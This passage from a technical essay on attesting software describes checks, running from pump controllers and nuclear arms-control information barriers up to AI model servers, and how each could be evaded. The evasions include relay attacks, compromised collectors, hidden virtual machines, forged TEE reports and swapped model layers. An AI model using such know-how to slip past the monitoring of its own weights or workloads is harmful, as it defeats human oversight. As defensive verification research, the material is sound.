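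The scheme also assumes that the phone is trustworthy and the attacker is out of earshot. Like the phone checks that use location or a camera, it suits owners better than inspectors.

### A person with a stopwatch

The engineer may be able to time the pump controller herself. Pressing a stopwatch at the start and the end adds an error of perhaps 0.2 seconds, so by the rule above she needs a gap of at least 1.2 seconds. A gap of three seconds gives her a comfortable margin. The number of repetitions is three seconds divided by the delay per repetition, which for the controller gives 16 million reads. The same calculation gives very different results for the other machines:

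| Machine and change | Measured or assumed slowdown | Repetitions for a gap of 3 s | Honest running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump controller, three added cycles per read | 13% | 16 million reads | 23 seconds |
| A100, one added instruction | 0.7% | About 830 runs | 7 minutes |
| RockPro64, one word swapped with main memory | 0.04% | 375,000 passes | 2 hours |
| RockPro64, one word swapped with device-control addresses | 0.01% | 1.5 million passes | 8 hours |

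The 830 half-second runs would keep the A100 busy for only seven minutes, but the verifier's host processor took 102 seconds to compute the expected answer for one run. Computing all 830 answers would take almost a day, although the verifier could choose the challenges and do this in advance. On the RockPro64, repeating the run for eight hours would still not solve the problem of differing crystals.

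A stopwatch seems practical for the controller. The engineer can bring a printed list of challenges and answers from her office, as with filled memory. The pump has to stop for less than half a minute.

She should start the stopwatch when she enters the last digit of the challenge, because the controller can begin as soon as it has the whole number. Malware can begin earlier by guessing that digit. If she pauses for two seconds before entering it, a correct guess gives the malware enough of a head start to beat the 24.5-second threshold. With hexadecimal digits, the guess would be correct about once in 16 attempts, so she should enter the last few digits quickly.

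The whole answer should also appear at once. If it takes two pages, altered software can show the first on time and finish calculating the second while the user reads the first. Because the challenge is fresh, four Base32 characters are enough, and they fit on one page.

Timing the answer with a stopwatch makes outside help easier, because 23 seconds is long enough for almost any other computer to do the calculation. The engineer therefore has to isolate the controller as strictly as she would for an erasure, and know about every processor inside its case. If another of them can do the calculation for the main processor, she can learn nothing about the software that runs the pump from a correct answer after 23 seconds.

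## Checking with a separate device

The engineer doesn't need a challenge or a stopwatch if she can remove the controller's memory chip and put it in her own reader. The reader copies every byte and computes the hash while the controller has no power. Altered software cannot give a false answer because it never runs. The reader can also compare all 256 bits with the reference value, so nobody has to read digits from a display.

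The person checking now has to trust that the reader receives the bytes actually in memory and that it reports them accurately. An engineer who built or bought the reader herself may be satisfied that its reports are accurate, but this is much harder to settle when the machine's owner and an inspector suspect each other.

### What answers the reader

Some kinds of storage hand over their contents through fixed circuits. Others contain a processor that decides what to return.

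| Storage | What answers the reader | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple memory chip in a socket | Fixed circuits | Someone may have substituted a look-alike with a processor inside |
| Microcontroller, through its debug port | Usually fixed circuits | Manufacturers often lock the port to protect their code |
| Microcontroller, through an ordinary serial port | The program under suspicion | The self-report problem returns in full |
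| Removable memory card | A small controller with its own firmware | Altered firmware could return false contents |
| Solid-state drive | A larger controller with its own firmware | The same |

Reading a small machine's contents is quick. The pump controller's 64 kilobytes take about six seconds at 115,200 bits per second, a common speed for serial connections.

Replacing a memory card may be better than reading it. The engineer can write the genuine image to a new card at her office, install it and take the old one away for examination. She then has to trust the new card's firmware but not the old card's.

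The machine must also run from the memory the verifier checked. An altered controller could run from a second chip elsewhere on the board and leave the socketed one unused. If the controller won't start without the socketed chip, that is only weak evidence that it runs from that chip, since hidden software could be written to start only when the chip is present. The verifier has to inspect the board, put the chip back herself and seal the cover.

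Gambling regulators have had to decide which software such a check should cover. The Arizona Department of Gaming's *Technical Standards* define "critical files" as those that affect a gaming device's play, operation or outcome, which is a sensible starting point for a recipe that lists files. The standards also count an authentication mismatch as an error condition, along with coin jams and low batteries. If the gaming device itself has to raise that error, altered software could suppress it, so an outside reader would be the better check.

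### When two parties distrust each other

A plant owner might object that the engineer's reader could copy proprietary code or write something to the chip. Researchers have worked on a more severe version of this problem in nuclear arms control since the late 1980s.

Suppose a country declares that a container holds a warhead due for dismantling. Inspectors could test this by measuring the radiation from the container, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that makes the measurement, analyzes it internally and shows only a simple result, such as a green or red light. It may test whether particular properties pass agreed thresholds, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, or compare the measurement with a template recorded from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

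The country being inspected is the host. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, defines the two kinds of assurance that the parties need:

- **Certification** is the process by which the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe to use in its facility and will not reveal secrets outside the agreement.
- **Authentication** is the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the equipment gives correct and complete data and that nobody has tampered with it.

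Either is fairly easy to achieve alone. They conflict over who handles the equipment last, because each side wants a final private examination, during which it could tamper with the equipment. Brotz therefore classifies equipment by the last party to have sole control of it. A commercial instrument that the host buys and prepares before the inspection counts as the host's.

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, favored the host over the inspectors. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it in their presence, and stored it between inspections. The equipment only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that nuclear material was absent. The inspectors mostly checked that the counter responded to a test source, and did little or nothing to examine its software.

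Information barriers make authentication harder because they hide the evidence an inspector would use to check them. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) observe that hosts appear to need total confidence while inspectors need only "appropriate" confidence. They argue that the difference is smaller than it looks because either party can veto the design and the host becomes the inspector on a return visit.

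### Hardware simple enough to inspect

One way to satisfy both sides is to build a device so simple that each side can understand all of it. Early American information barriers were far too complex for that. One used five computers, and a successor ran Windows XP. In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser built a cheaper barrier on a small commercial board that ran Linux. Its software was open, but part of the board's design was not, so they regarded the board as an interim solution.

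In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a current one. Enthusiasts have reconstructed the processor's complete circuit from photographs and built a working copy from individual transistors.

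Kütt and Glaser added one circuit board to power a radiation detector and another to digitize its signals. The program occupies about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory. It sorts 262,144 detections by energy, combines them into twelve ranges, and compares the count in each range, Mᵢ, with the template's count, Tᵢ:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Random variation adds about 1 to the total for each range. A range with 10,000 counts in the template and 10,700 in the measurement would add 49. The totals from 150 measurements of a cobalt source were clearly separate from the totals from 150 measurements of the same source with a little caesium nearby. Each measurement took two to three minutes.

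Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust 1970s hardware such as the 6502 processor. It has too little capacity to hide much, and nobody in the 1970s could have planned a backdoor for an inspection device that did not yet exist. But manufacturers still produce the 6502, and a modern chip with many more transistors would fit inside the same package. The second reason therefore holds only if the parties can establish that the chip is old or that its circuit matches the original. Kütt and Glaser planned to investigate both, using high-resolution X-rays to examine the circuit.

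They were also considering storing the software on punched cards instead of memory chips. With one byte in each of a card's 80 columns, the whole program would fit on about fifty cards. An inspector could hold each card against a reference card in front of a lamp and see any difference, without needing a hash or another computer.

### Dividing the supply between the parties

A design from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, makes each party responsible for the parts that matter most to it. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) divides the barrier into a "red side", which handles the secret measurement, and a "black side", which receives only the harmless result and communicates with the user. The host supplies the red side's hardware, and the inspector supplies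 its firmware. Each party has its own black side.

The host can then be confident that the hardware contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspector can be confident that the calculation is the right one. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) had proposed a related division, in which one party provides a module in a way that lets the other trust it.

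The weak point seems to be the boundary between hardware and firmware. The inspector has to know that the host's hardware runs her firmware, which is the original attestation problem again. The host has to examine her firmware for ways it could encode secrets in the permitted result. In *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (2023), an earlier account of the project, Brotz, Polack and colleagues chose a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic circuits the user can configure. An FPGA has fewer superfluous functions for an attacker to exploit than a microprocessor, but the inspector still has to confirm its configuration.

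### Opening some of the copies

After an inspection, the host could hand the device over for dismantling, as the Hash Box's designers intend. This is much harder with a device that has measured a warhead, because the host may fear that it still holds some of the data. One of MacArthur and colleagues' design principles is that a device should store nothing secret once it is switched off, but the host would have to be certain of this before handing it over.

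The inspector can instead take home copies of the device that have never measured anything. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes a procedure in which the host presents several supposedly identical devices. The inspector randomly picks one for the measurement and one or more to take apart at her own facility, where she has plenty of time.

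Suppose there are ten devices, the host has altered one, and the inspector opens three. The chance that she misses the altered device is

9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 = 7/10

so she catches the host 30% of the time. The altered device is useful to the host only if she happens to choose it for the measurement, which has a 10% chance. The other 60% of the time it remains among the spares. The host can improve its odds of a successful deception slightly by altering a second device, but at a much higher risk of exposure:

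| Altered devices out of ten | Chance that the inspector opens one | Chance that she uses one and opens none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 83% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 92% | 6.0% |

If the host alters one device in a new batch of ten at each of five inspections, the inspector has an 83% chance of opening at least one altered device. Even the 30% chance at a single inspection might deter a host that fears exposure, but it would not satisfy an inspector who wants certainty after one visit.

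These figures assume that she recognizes an altered device whenever she opens one. If her examination finds only half of alterations, the 30% falls to 15%. Random selection also gives no protection against a hidden function built into all ten devices. Every copy then looks the same, so only a good examination can find the function.

The devices must also stay unchanged after the selection. MacArthur and colleagues say that random selection changes the authentication problem without solving it. The inspector is less constrained by time and access, but must keep track of one device inside the host's facility and of others on the journey home. They recommend building the equipment from modules small enough to transport easily but large enough to keep in sight.

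### Two devices reading the same bytes

Two parties who cannot agree on one trusted checker could each bring their own and have both read the same data. Brotz and colleagues' separate black sides are a step in this direction. The idea seems better suited to a software digest than to a warhead measurement, because both devices should produce exactly the same 256 bits. A host and an inspector could do it as follows:

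1. Both devices read the memory chip through the same cable and compute its digest. They stay in view of both parties, with a cover over the inspector's display.
2. The host looks under the cover and compares that digest with the one on its own device.
3. If they match, the host removes the cover, and the inspector compares her device's digest with her reference value.

The inspector relies only on her own device for authentication, while the host's device is used for certification. If the two digests match, the inspector's device is displaying only what the host's device has also calculated, so the display cannot be leaking stolen code. The host would still want to shield the room against radio signals and keep or destroy the inspector's device afterwards, because that device has read the entire image. Similar pairs of devices might be useful as network taps at AI data centers.

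If the digests differ, at least one device is faulty or dishonest, but neither party can prove which. They could repeat the reading with fresh devices from batches that both sides have sampled. A host could also falsely claim a mismatch under the cover to avoid an unfavorable result, so the parties would have to agree beforehand that a repeated refusal counts as a failed inspection.

### Testing what the machine does

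An accurate reading of the software cannot reveal whether a sensor's hardware has been altered. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) therefore test the behavior of the whole instrument. Fuzz testing gives a program random inputs to see whether it fails. Differential fuzz testing gives the same random inputs to two systems, or to one system at two different times, and compares the outputs.

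The inspector first runs the instrument with a secret series of random settings and records the results. The host then receives the instrument for certification, and the two parties make their measurements together. When the inspector gets the instrument back, she repeats the series. She must get it back immediately after the joint measurement, or the host could undo any tampering.

Vavrek and colleagues tried this on a gamma-ray detector connected to a small Linux computer. Each series consisted of 100 measurements of a caesium source, lasting 30 seconds each, or 50 minutes altogether. The detector counts gamma rays in 1,024 energy channels. Radioactive decay is random, so even an untouched instrument never gives exactly the same counts twice. The researchers therefore compared each original measurement p with its repetition p′ using

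χ²/ν = (1/1024) × Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ)

This value should be close to 1 if the two measurements differ only by chance. An alarm sounds if any of the 100 values exceeds a threshold.

| Simulated tampering | Threshold | Values over the threshold, untouched instrument | Values over the threshold, altered instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates 10% of detections during the hour of the inspection | 2 | 0 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
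| Adjusts the total count toward an expected value | 4 | 1 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

In the first case, the random settings included the computer's clock time, which varied over three hours. About a third of the measurements fell within the hour when the altered code was active, so the test seems to have caught nearly all of those. In the second case, unusual detector settings changed the total count, and the altered code's attempted correction of that count exposed the alteration.

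The tampering was in a software library, not the measurement program, so a hash of the program's source code would have matched. A digest of the entire disk would have exposed the tampering if the reference value covered the library. The stronger argument for fuzz testing is that it might also detect altered firmware or hardware in the detector, but the experiment did not test for either.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain. The one high value from an untouched instrument, which may have come from the detector starting up, would have triggered an alarm for the whole series, so one of the two clean series would have given a false alarm. The researchers had already raised the second threshold to allow for changes in the surroundings, an adjustment they call somewhat ad hoc. Temperature strongly affects this type of detector, and they ran each pair of series in the same place within a few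 hours, whereas a real inspection might separate them by weeks and thousands of kilometers.

A random test also finds only behavior that it triggers. Vavrek and colleagues point out that altered code could stay inactive until it detected uranium or plutonium, so a test with caesium would never activate it. Inspectors might need samples of weapons material, which would make the test much harder to carry out. The method is also poorly suited to information barriers, which typically give only one to six bits of output and have few settings to vary.

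The pump controller would be easier to test than a radiation detector. The engineer could feed it simulated sensor readings and compare its pump commands with those of a reference controller at her office. If the program is deterministic, the commands should match exactly, apart from small timing differences.

### Chips with hidden functions

All of these strategies eventually depend on somebody examining a chip and concluding that it does what it should and nothing else. No accepted method can establish that it does nothing else. Brotz distinguishes exact comparison, such as checking firmware against a hash, from functional comparison, which determines whether a circuit or program does everything in the agreed requirements and nothing more. Exact comparison is easy once a trusted copy exists, but producing that copy requires functional comparisons, and he says that in many cases the tools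 for those are still research projects or do not exist.

*Formal Methods for Provably Secure Software and Firmware* (Whyatt, Powers and colleagues, 2024) seeks tools that can prove mathematically that a program does "no more and no less" than it should. Such a proof would not cover the chip that runs the program. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) warns that someone can manipulate hardware below the level of its transistors, so even a perfect picture of a 6502's circuit might not reveal tampering. Philippe and d'Errico therefore designed a neutron sensor that doesn't depend on trusted electronics.

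Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that thirty years of research had not produced a viable information barrier that both sides could accept. Padilla, Siefert and colleagues likewise say that the crux of the verification problem is the difficulty of building a barrier that inspectors can authenticate. This record gives little reason to hope that rival parties will soon agree on a trusted checker for software.

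A checker that only computes digests has a simpler job, though. If the inspector gives it a fresh challenge, as with the Hash Box, a rigged checker can hide an alteration only if it has a copy of the genuine image. A 6502 can address only 64 kilobytes of memory at once, and the parties can inspect the memory chips around it. The host would therefore have to hide a large extra memory in the device, and X-rays are more likely to reveal that than to reveal a few changed transistors.

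Such simple hardware is slow. At a rough estimate of 100,000 clock cycles per 64-byte block, a 6502 running at 1 MHz could compute the SHA-256 hash of the pump controller's 64-kilobyte image in under two minutes. A 4-gigabyte disk would take about eleven weeks.

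## Measuring a model server

At the same rate, a 6502 would need about fifty years to hash a terabyte, a plausible size for the weights of a large AI model (the numbers it acquires in training and uses to compute its answers). Checking a model server, the machine or cluster that runs such a model to answer requests, therefore requires hardware far too complex to inspect transistor by transistor. The server's software is also harder to specify than the pump controller's, because operators replace some parts about once a year and change others with every request.

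Customers have as much reason as inspectors to want such a check. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that a provider could quietly substitute a cheaper model. Customers also have no proof that the model serving them is the one that went through safety evaluations.

### What determines the server's answers

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a commercial model service into five layers: the supply of the model, the program that runs it, the interface that customers call, the assembly of the text sent to the model, and the use of its output. The provider usually controls the first three, while the application developer assembles the text, so no single party can supply every reference value.

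The table breaks these layers down into components. The rates of change are estimates and vary between providers.

| Component | What it does | Typical change | Part of the manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware of accelerators, network cards and management controllers | Starts and supervises the hardware | Yearly, or sooner for security fixes | Stable |
| Kernel and drivers | Give programs access to the hardware | Yearly, or sooner for security fixes | Stable |
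| Inference engine | Runs the model on incoming requests | New versions every few weeks | Stable, if the operator freezes the version |
| Base weights | Determine how the model responds | Yearly, or with each new model | Stable |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbers the model works on | With the weights | Stable |
| Adapters | Add small sets of weights that specialize the model | Weekly, or per request | Changing |
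| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Weekly, or per request | Changing |
| Filters | Block or flag requests and answers | Weekly | Changing |
| Request routing | Chooses the machine and model for each request | Rules weekly, choices per request | Rules in the changing part |
| Sampling settings | Control how randomly the model picks its next word | Per request | Limits in the stable part |

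The inference engine affects every answer, so it belongs with the stable components, but its developers release new versions quickly. For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) collected data over several weeks and used two successive versions of one engine.

Any of these components can change the answers even if all the others are genuine. If someone swapped the tokenizer's entries for "safe" and "unsafe", the genuine weights would treat each word as the other. Startup options are easier to forget than whole components, but feature switches, environment variables and command-line arguments can all alter what a measured program does. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits's audit of WhatsApp's private AI service heavily emphasized incomplete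 measurements as a source of vulnerabilities. She considers such omissions perhaps the most likely way for a design to fail.

### A manifest with two levels

A root hash over everything in the table would change several times a week, so any printed reference value would quickly go out of date. A two-level manifest would avoid this. The design below is a proposal, not a working system.

R = root(firmware, kernel and drivers, inference engine, weights, tokenizer, rules)

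C = root(adapters, system prompt, filters, routing rules, version number)

R stays the same for months, while C changes whenever the provider edits the system prompt or a filter. The rules in R specify the public key that must sign each new C, the permitted range of sampling settings, and any limits on adapters. R also covers the inference engine, which rejects any second-level manifest that breaks these rules. In confidential containers, a measured program similarly enforces a policy file.

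How much an inspector can learn from R depends on how strict the rules are. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes services that manage a public base model and specialized adapters separately. If the rules accept any adapter with the provider's signature, the provider can change the model's behavior considerably without changing R. An inspector should therefore insist that the rules list the digests of the permitted adapters. The system prompt needs similar attention because, as Ruiloba Portilla notes, prompt changes can shift a model's behavior dramatically. The inspector could read R on each visit and collect a log of every C since the previous visit.

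### One terabyte of weights

Suppose the weights occupy 1 terabyte on the server's drives.

1. The server reads the files at 10 gigabytes a second, which takes 100 seconds.
2. It divides them into a million blocks of 1 megabyte and hashes each block. If one core hashes 2 gigabytes a second, a reasonable assumption for a processor with built-in SHA-256 instructions, it needs 500 seconds. Five cores need 100 seconds and keep pace with the drives.
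3. As with the 4-gigabyte disk, the million digests form a Merkle tree with twenty levels that takes up about 64 megabytes.
4. The server combines the root of this tree with the other stable entries to get R.
5. The inspector reads the first 80 bits of R as twenty hexadecimal digits, for example 5E07 C3B9 41FA 8D26 90E4.

If the server hashes while it reads, the time for S gigabytes is

time = max( S / r , S / (n × h) )

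where r is the reading speed, n the number of cores and h the hashing speed of one core. A sixth core saves no time here because the drives cannot deliver data any faster. A single hash over all the files would take 500 seconds however many cores the server had, since each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the previous one. Smaller blocks would make the tree unwieldy. With 4-kilobyte blocks, it would take up about 16 gigabytes.

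The recipe also has to specify the order and format of the weights. The Hash Box sorts its digests numerically, which is harmless for photographs. If a recipe did the same with the digests of a model's layers, someone could swap two layers and get a very different model with the same root hash. Gloria Z similarly warns against checking too early in loading. Many servers convert weights to a less precise format as they load them, to save memory, so the manifest has to cover the conversion settings or the converted weights. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running this conversion inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the digests of the original and converted weights.

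An 80-bit code is enough against an outsider, but the provider prepares both the model that evaluators see and the one that customers get, so it can search for any two manifests with the same code. At a trillion tries a second, it would find a pair in a couple of seconds. To prevent this, the inspector would have to compare 40 hexadecimal digits instead of 20.

If she used a fresh challenge, as with the pump controller, she would need to compare only five digits. Whatever computes the measurement would first fix R, then display the first five digits of H(challenge ‖ R).

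### Sixty-four nodes and one code

A large service runs on many servers, or nodes. If 64 nodes each read a copy of the weights from their own drives, they can all finish in the same 100 seconds. If they instead share a storage system that delivers 10 gigabytes a second in total, they need an hour and 47 minutes.

Comparing 64 separate codes would take an inspector a little over an hour, at about a minute each. One code for the whole cluster is quicker to read:

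K = root( (ID₁, R₁), (ID₂, R₂), …, (ID₆₄, R₆₄) )

The identity numbers stop one node's result from counting twice. This tree has six levels, so six digests are enough to check one node against K.

But some machine has to collect the 64 values and calculate K. If that collector is compromised, it can use the genuine R for a node that is running something else, or leave out a 65th node. This is the same self-report problem as with the pump controller. If the collector verifies every node's signed answer to a fresh challenge, it has to take less on trust, but the inspector still has to trust the collector. She also needs to count the nodes herself and match their identities to the machines in the racks.

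She could use her own checking device as the collector if the owner lets her connect it. Otherwise, she could choose ten nodes at random and read their codes individually. If eight of the 64 nodes run altered software, she has a 76% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one node does, the chance falls to 16%.

### Reading the drives, or timing the processors

All of this assumes that R comes from an honest measurement. The methods already described for small machines can provide one, but each covers a different part of the server.

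| Method | What it measures | What the inspector has to trust | Main gap on a model server |
|---|---|---|---|
| External reader | Files on the drives | Her reader and the drives' firmware | Does not show what the server loads into memory |
| Timed answer | A small checksum program, which then hashes other software | Exact knowledge of the hardware, and no outside help | No practical version yet for GPUs |
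| TEEs on the CPU and GPU | The software that starts, and whatever it hashes | The chip makers, their keys, and whoever has custody of the machine | Covers one virtual machine, not the whole server |

An external reader could hash the drives in a few minutes and compare all 256 bits. It would not detect a server that loads a different model over the network after the inspector leaves, and it cannot read most of the firmware in the table.

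The inspector could instead have the owner wipe the server's memory and then supply the image from her own storage. Sending 1 terabyte over a 400-gigabit-per-second link takes 20 seconds. She would know which weights the server received, although malicious software could survive in the small part of memory that current wipes leave untouched.

Timing has so far been tried on a single A100, and newer servers contain eight or more GPUs with fast links between them. It also fits poorly with GPU TEEs. Asad and Grunseid explain that Nvidia deliberately restricts fine-grained GPU timers in its protected mode because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. In one of their tests, leftover activity from an earlier run made a 2% slowdown look like 16%, and restarting the machine removed the error. An extra instruction in Ivanov and colleagues' checksum slowed the A100 by only 0.7%, so an error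 as large as the one in that test would hide the slowdown.

### What a TEE signs

TEEs are the only one of these methods that companies already use for AI services. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists attestation of the running workload among the guarantees that a service provider gives. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the basic signed statement as

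σ = Sign_sk( H(code), nonce )

Here the nonce is the verifier's challenge and sk is a signing key that the hardware protects. In a confidential virtual machine, the code is the initial contents of the machine's memory. The weights are usually too large to include there, so the server loads them later and the basic statement does not cover them.

Imamura describes how to add them:

1. The processor measures the virtual machine as it starts, including the inference server, whose source code is public.
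2. The inference server hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. It puts the digest in a field of the signed report that software can fill, or adds it to a protected running register.
4. The processor signs the report, and the verifier compares both measurements with her reference values.

The verifier accepts the weights' digest because she has checked the code that computed it. That code has to hash the same bytes it uses. If it hashes the files on the drive and then reads them again to load the model, a dishonest host can supply genuine weights the first time and different ones the second. The server should therefore copy each block into protected memory, hash it there and use that copy.

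Hashing a terabyte of weights for every challenge would be impractical, so Duddu and He's design hashes them once at startup and reuses the digest in later attestations. The reused digest would not reveal changes made to the weights after startup, which the TEE's memory protection is supposed to prevent.

The GPUs need separate evidence because the processor's report doesn't cover them. An Nvidia GPU signs its own report with its own key, and the report includes firmware measurements made by a fixed part of the chip. The program that starts the virtual machine can request this report and add the result to its own evidence. According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted link to the processor only after this chain of evidence passes verification.

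The protection now slows a server little enough for ordinary use. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, compared the same server with and without it. The server had eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, each with 183 gigabytes of usable memory, which together could hold the terabyte of weights in the example. A well-configured service lost 1% to 3% of its throughput, while one with unsuitable settings lost 30% to 40%. The protected link carried about 10 gigabytes a second to each GPU, so loading an eighth of the weights onto each one would take about 13 seconds. They assumed the hardware was secure and did not measure how long attestation takes.

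*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which measured CPU and GPU TEEs running Llama 2 models, calls TEEs the only pragmatic way to protect inference. That seems fair given the alternatives for confidentiality, but an inspector needs more from a TEE than a customer who wants privacy does.

### What the signature leaves open

The signed report describes one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a host, could start a second one with another model and no monitoring. The two would be isolated, so the first could not detect the second. She estimates that in a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hidden 1% of the capacity would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. That total is a threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

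Evidence about the rest of the data center is incomplete. Aarne says in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that CPUs, GPUs and network chips can already attest to some of their own properties, but that these technologies are a patchwork. He proposes extending them to entire data centers and adding tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls. Agreements and regulations could not require this without precise standards, which do not yet exist.

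The signing keys are a more basic weakness. An owner under inspection has physical access to every server and could target the keys with cheap memory-bus attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their TEEs' threat models. Imamura proposes a neutral host for his audit tools, but doing the same for the model server would mean moving it out of its owner's control.

Someone who controls the manufacturer's certificates doesn't need a chip to forge a report because, as Gloria Z notes, anyone able to certify a key could produce valid reports for any measurement. She doubts that rival governments would rely entirely on chip makers based in one country. Requiring signatures from a processor and a GPU made by different companies would help only if no single government could pressure both companies.

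The inspector cannot check a digital signature by eye, so a design based on TEEs also needs a checking device that she trusts. The device needs the chip makers' certificates and a recent list of firmware versions with known flaws, which someone has to bring to an air-gapped site. The device can compare all 256 bits of R, so she would read a short code only to confirm that it holds the same reference value as her printed sheet.

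### Phones that check the server

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that a user's device passes to Apple's servers, leaves the comparison entirely to devices. Gloria Z groups Apple's design with those of WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil. All four are in production and follow the same pattern. Each company opens its server software to audit or lists releases in a transparency log. The user's device verifies the server's attestation and then opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected part of the server.

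The device does this each time it creates a session, and it checks every digit, including the middle ones that a person might skip. The designs also try to prevent anyone who controls the routing of requests from steering one person to a compromised server, for example by using relays that can hide who is sending a request.

The user has to trust the device and whoever wrote the software on it. Apple supplies both the phone and the server, so the check seems more useful against intruders and dishonest data center staff than against Apple. Independent researchers can reduce the need to trust Apple by examining the published releases, but an ordinary user sees no digest to compare.

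Customers of other services cannot install the same protection themselves, because the provider must first run suitable hardware and publish reference values. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defenses for model services and found that customers acting alone could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider.

### Models on personal devices

When a manufacturer installs a model on a phone or other personal device and wants to stop resellers from replacing it, the roles are reversed, with the manufacturer as the verifier and whoever holds the device as the adversary. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a check for this case. The device's TEE may have only 10 to 32 megabytes of protected memory by default, far too little for the model, so the researchers enlarge this memory and check a few layers at a time.

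Before the device ships, the manufacturer slightly adjusts the weights so that each layer carries a watermark, a hidden signature that appears in the layer's output when it receives certain secret inputs. While the model is running:

1. A timer in the TEE requests a check, by default after every 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
2. The TEE picks a few layers at random, and the device copies them into protected memory.
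3. The TEE runs the secret inputs through each copied layer and looks for the signature.
4. If any signature is wrong or the copies do not arrive in time, the device stops the model.

If the model has L layers, an attacker has altered t of them, and the TEE checks k layers in each of r rounds, the attacker escapes detection with probability

P = [ C(L − t, k) / C(L, k) ]ʳ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a model with 36 layers, four of them altered, and four checked per round, one round misses the change 61% of the time. A conversation of 1,000 tokens has ten rounds, which reduces this to 0.7%. An attacker who alters only one layer does much better and escapes 31% of such conversations. It would take about 4,000 tokens to bring that below 1%.

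In tests on six models with 1 to 15 billion weights, every watermarked model passed and every unmarked one failed. When the researchers retrained four of the 32 layers in one model, exactly those four failed. The checks slowed the models by 8% to 9% on average, whereas running a whole model inside the TEE increased the time per token by 473% to 626%.

Zhang and colleagues did not compare their watermarks with an ordinary hash. Since the TEE already receives a copy of each chosen layer, it could hash the copy and detect any changed bit without altering the weights beforehand. Their design relies on a trustworthy operating system to report changes to the memory that holds the model, whereas most of the designs in earlier sections have to detect a compromised operating system. The device gives its user no digest to read, though the manufacturer's aim doesn't require one.

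### A data center with fixed software

A short code is much more practical where the operator rarely changes anything. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities to protect trained models from the most advanced government adversaries. They would use strict separation between parts of the system, data diodes, fixed software with few features, and formal proofs for the most critical components. According to the report, operators could build them now with proven technology.

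Fixed software would simplify the two-level manifest. The operator could move the filters, the routing rules, the permitted adapters and the provider's system prompt into the stable part, so R would cover nearly everything except the users' requests and the settings that vary with them. The same printed reference value could remain valid for months. If the software also had few features, reviewers would have less to read before approving that value.

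Data diodes would make remote attestation harder. A challenge could enter with the incoming requests, but the signed report would have to leave through a separate outgoing link. Someone inside the building could avoid this problem by connecting a checking device directly to the servers, but the design also restricts physical access. An operator who wants outside inspection would have to make an exception for the inspector and her equipment, and would then face the same conflict between certification and authentication as in arms control.

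RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These limits would burden a commercial provider that updates its filters every week. Even at an isolated site, each security fix would require a new review, root hash and printed sheet, and the servers would keep running the flawed version until all three were ready.

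## Linking the measured server to the answers users receive

An inspector who has confirmed R on all 64 nodes of a cluster still does not know whether those nodes answer users' requests. The provider's router could send the requests to another building, where a cheaper model answers them. This is the relay attack with the roles exchanged, since genuine machines answer the inspector while other machines answer the users. The provider could also load different software soon after the inspector leaves, or run undeclared work, such as training an unevaluated model, alongside the declared service.

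Customers can check the answers they get for signs of rerouting and changed software. Undeclared work may never produce an answer that a customer sees, so detecting it requires watching everything that enters and leaves the machines.

### A signed receipt for each answer

Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a standard format for evidence that accompanies a single answer. The document is an Internet-Draft, which the Internet Engineering Task Force regards as work in progress, and this version expires in January 2027. After each answer, the server's software signs a short record from inside a TEE:

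receipt = Sign_sk( H(model), H(request), H(answer), H(hardware report), measurements, time, nonce )

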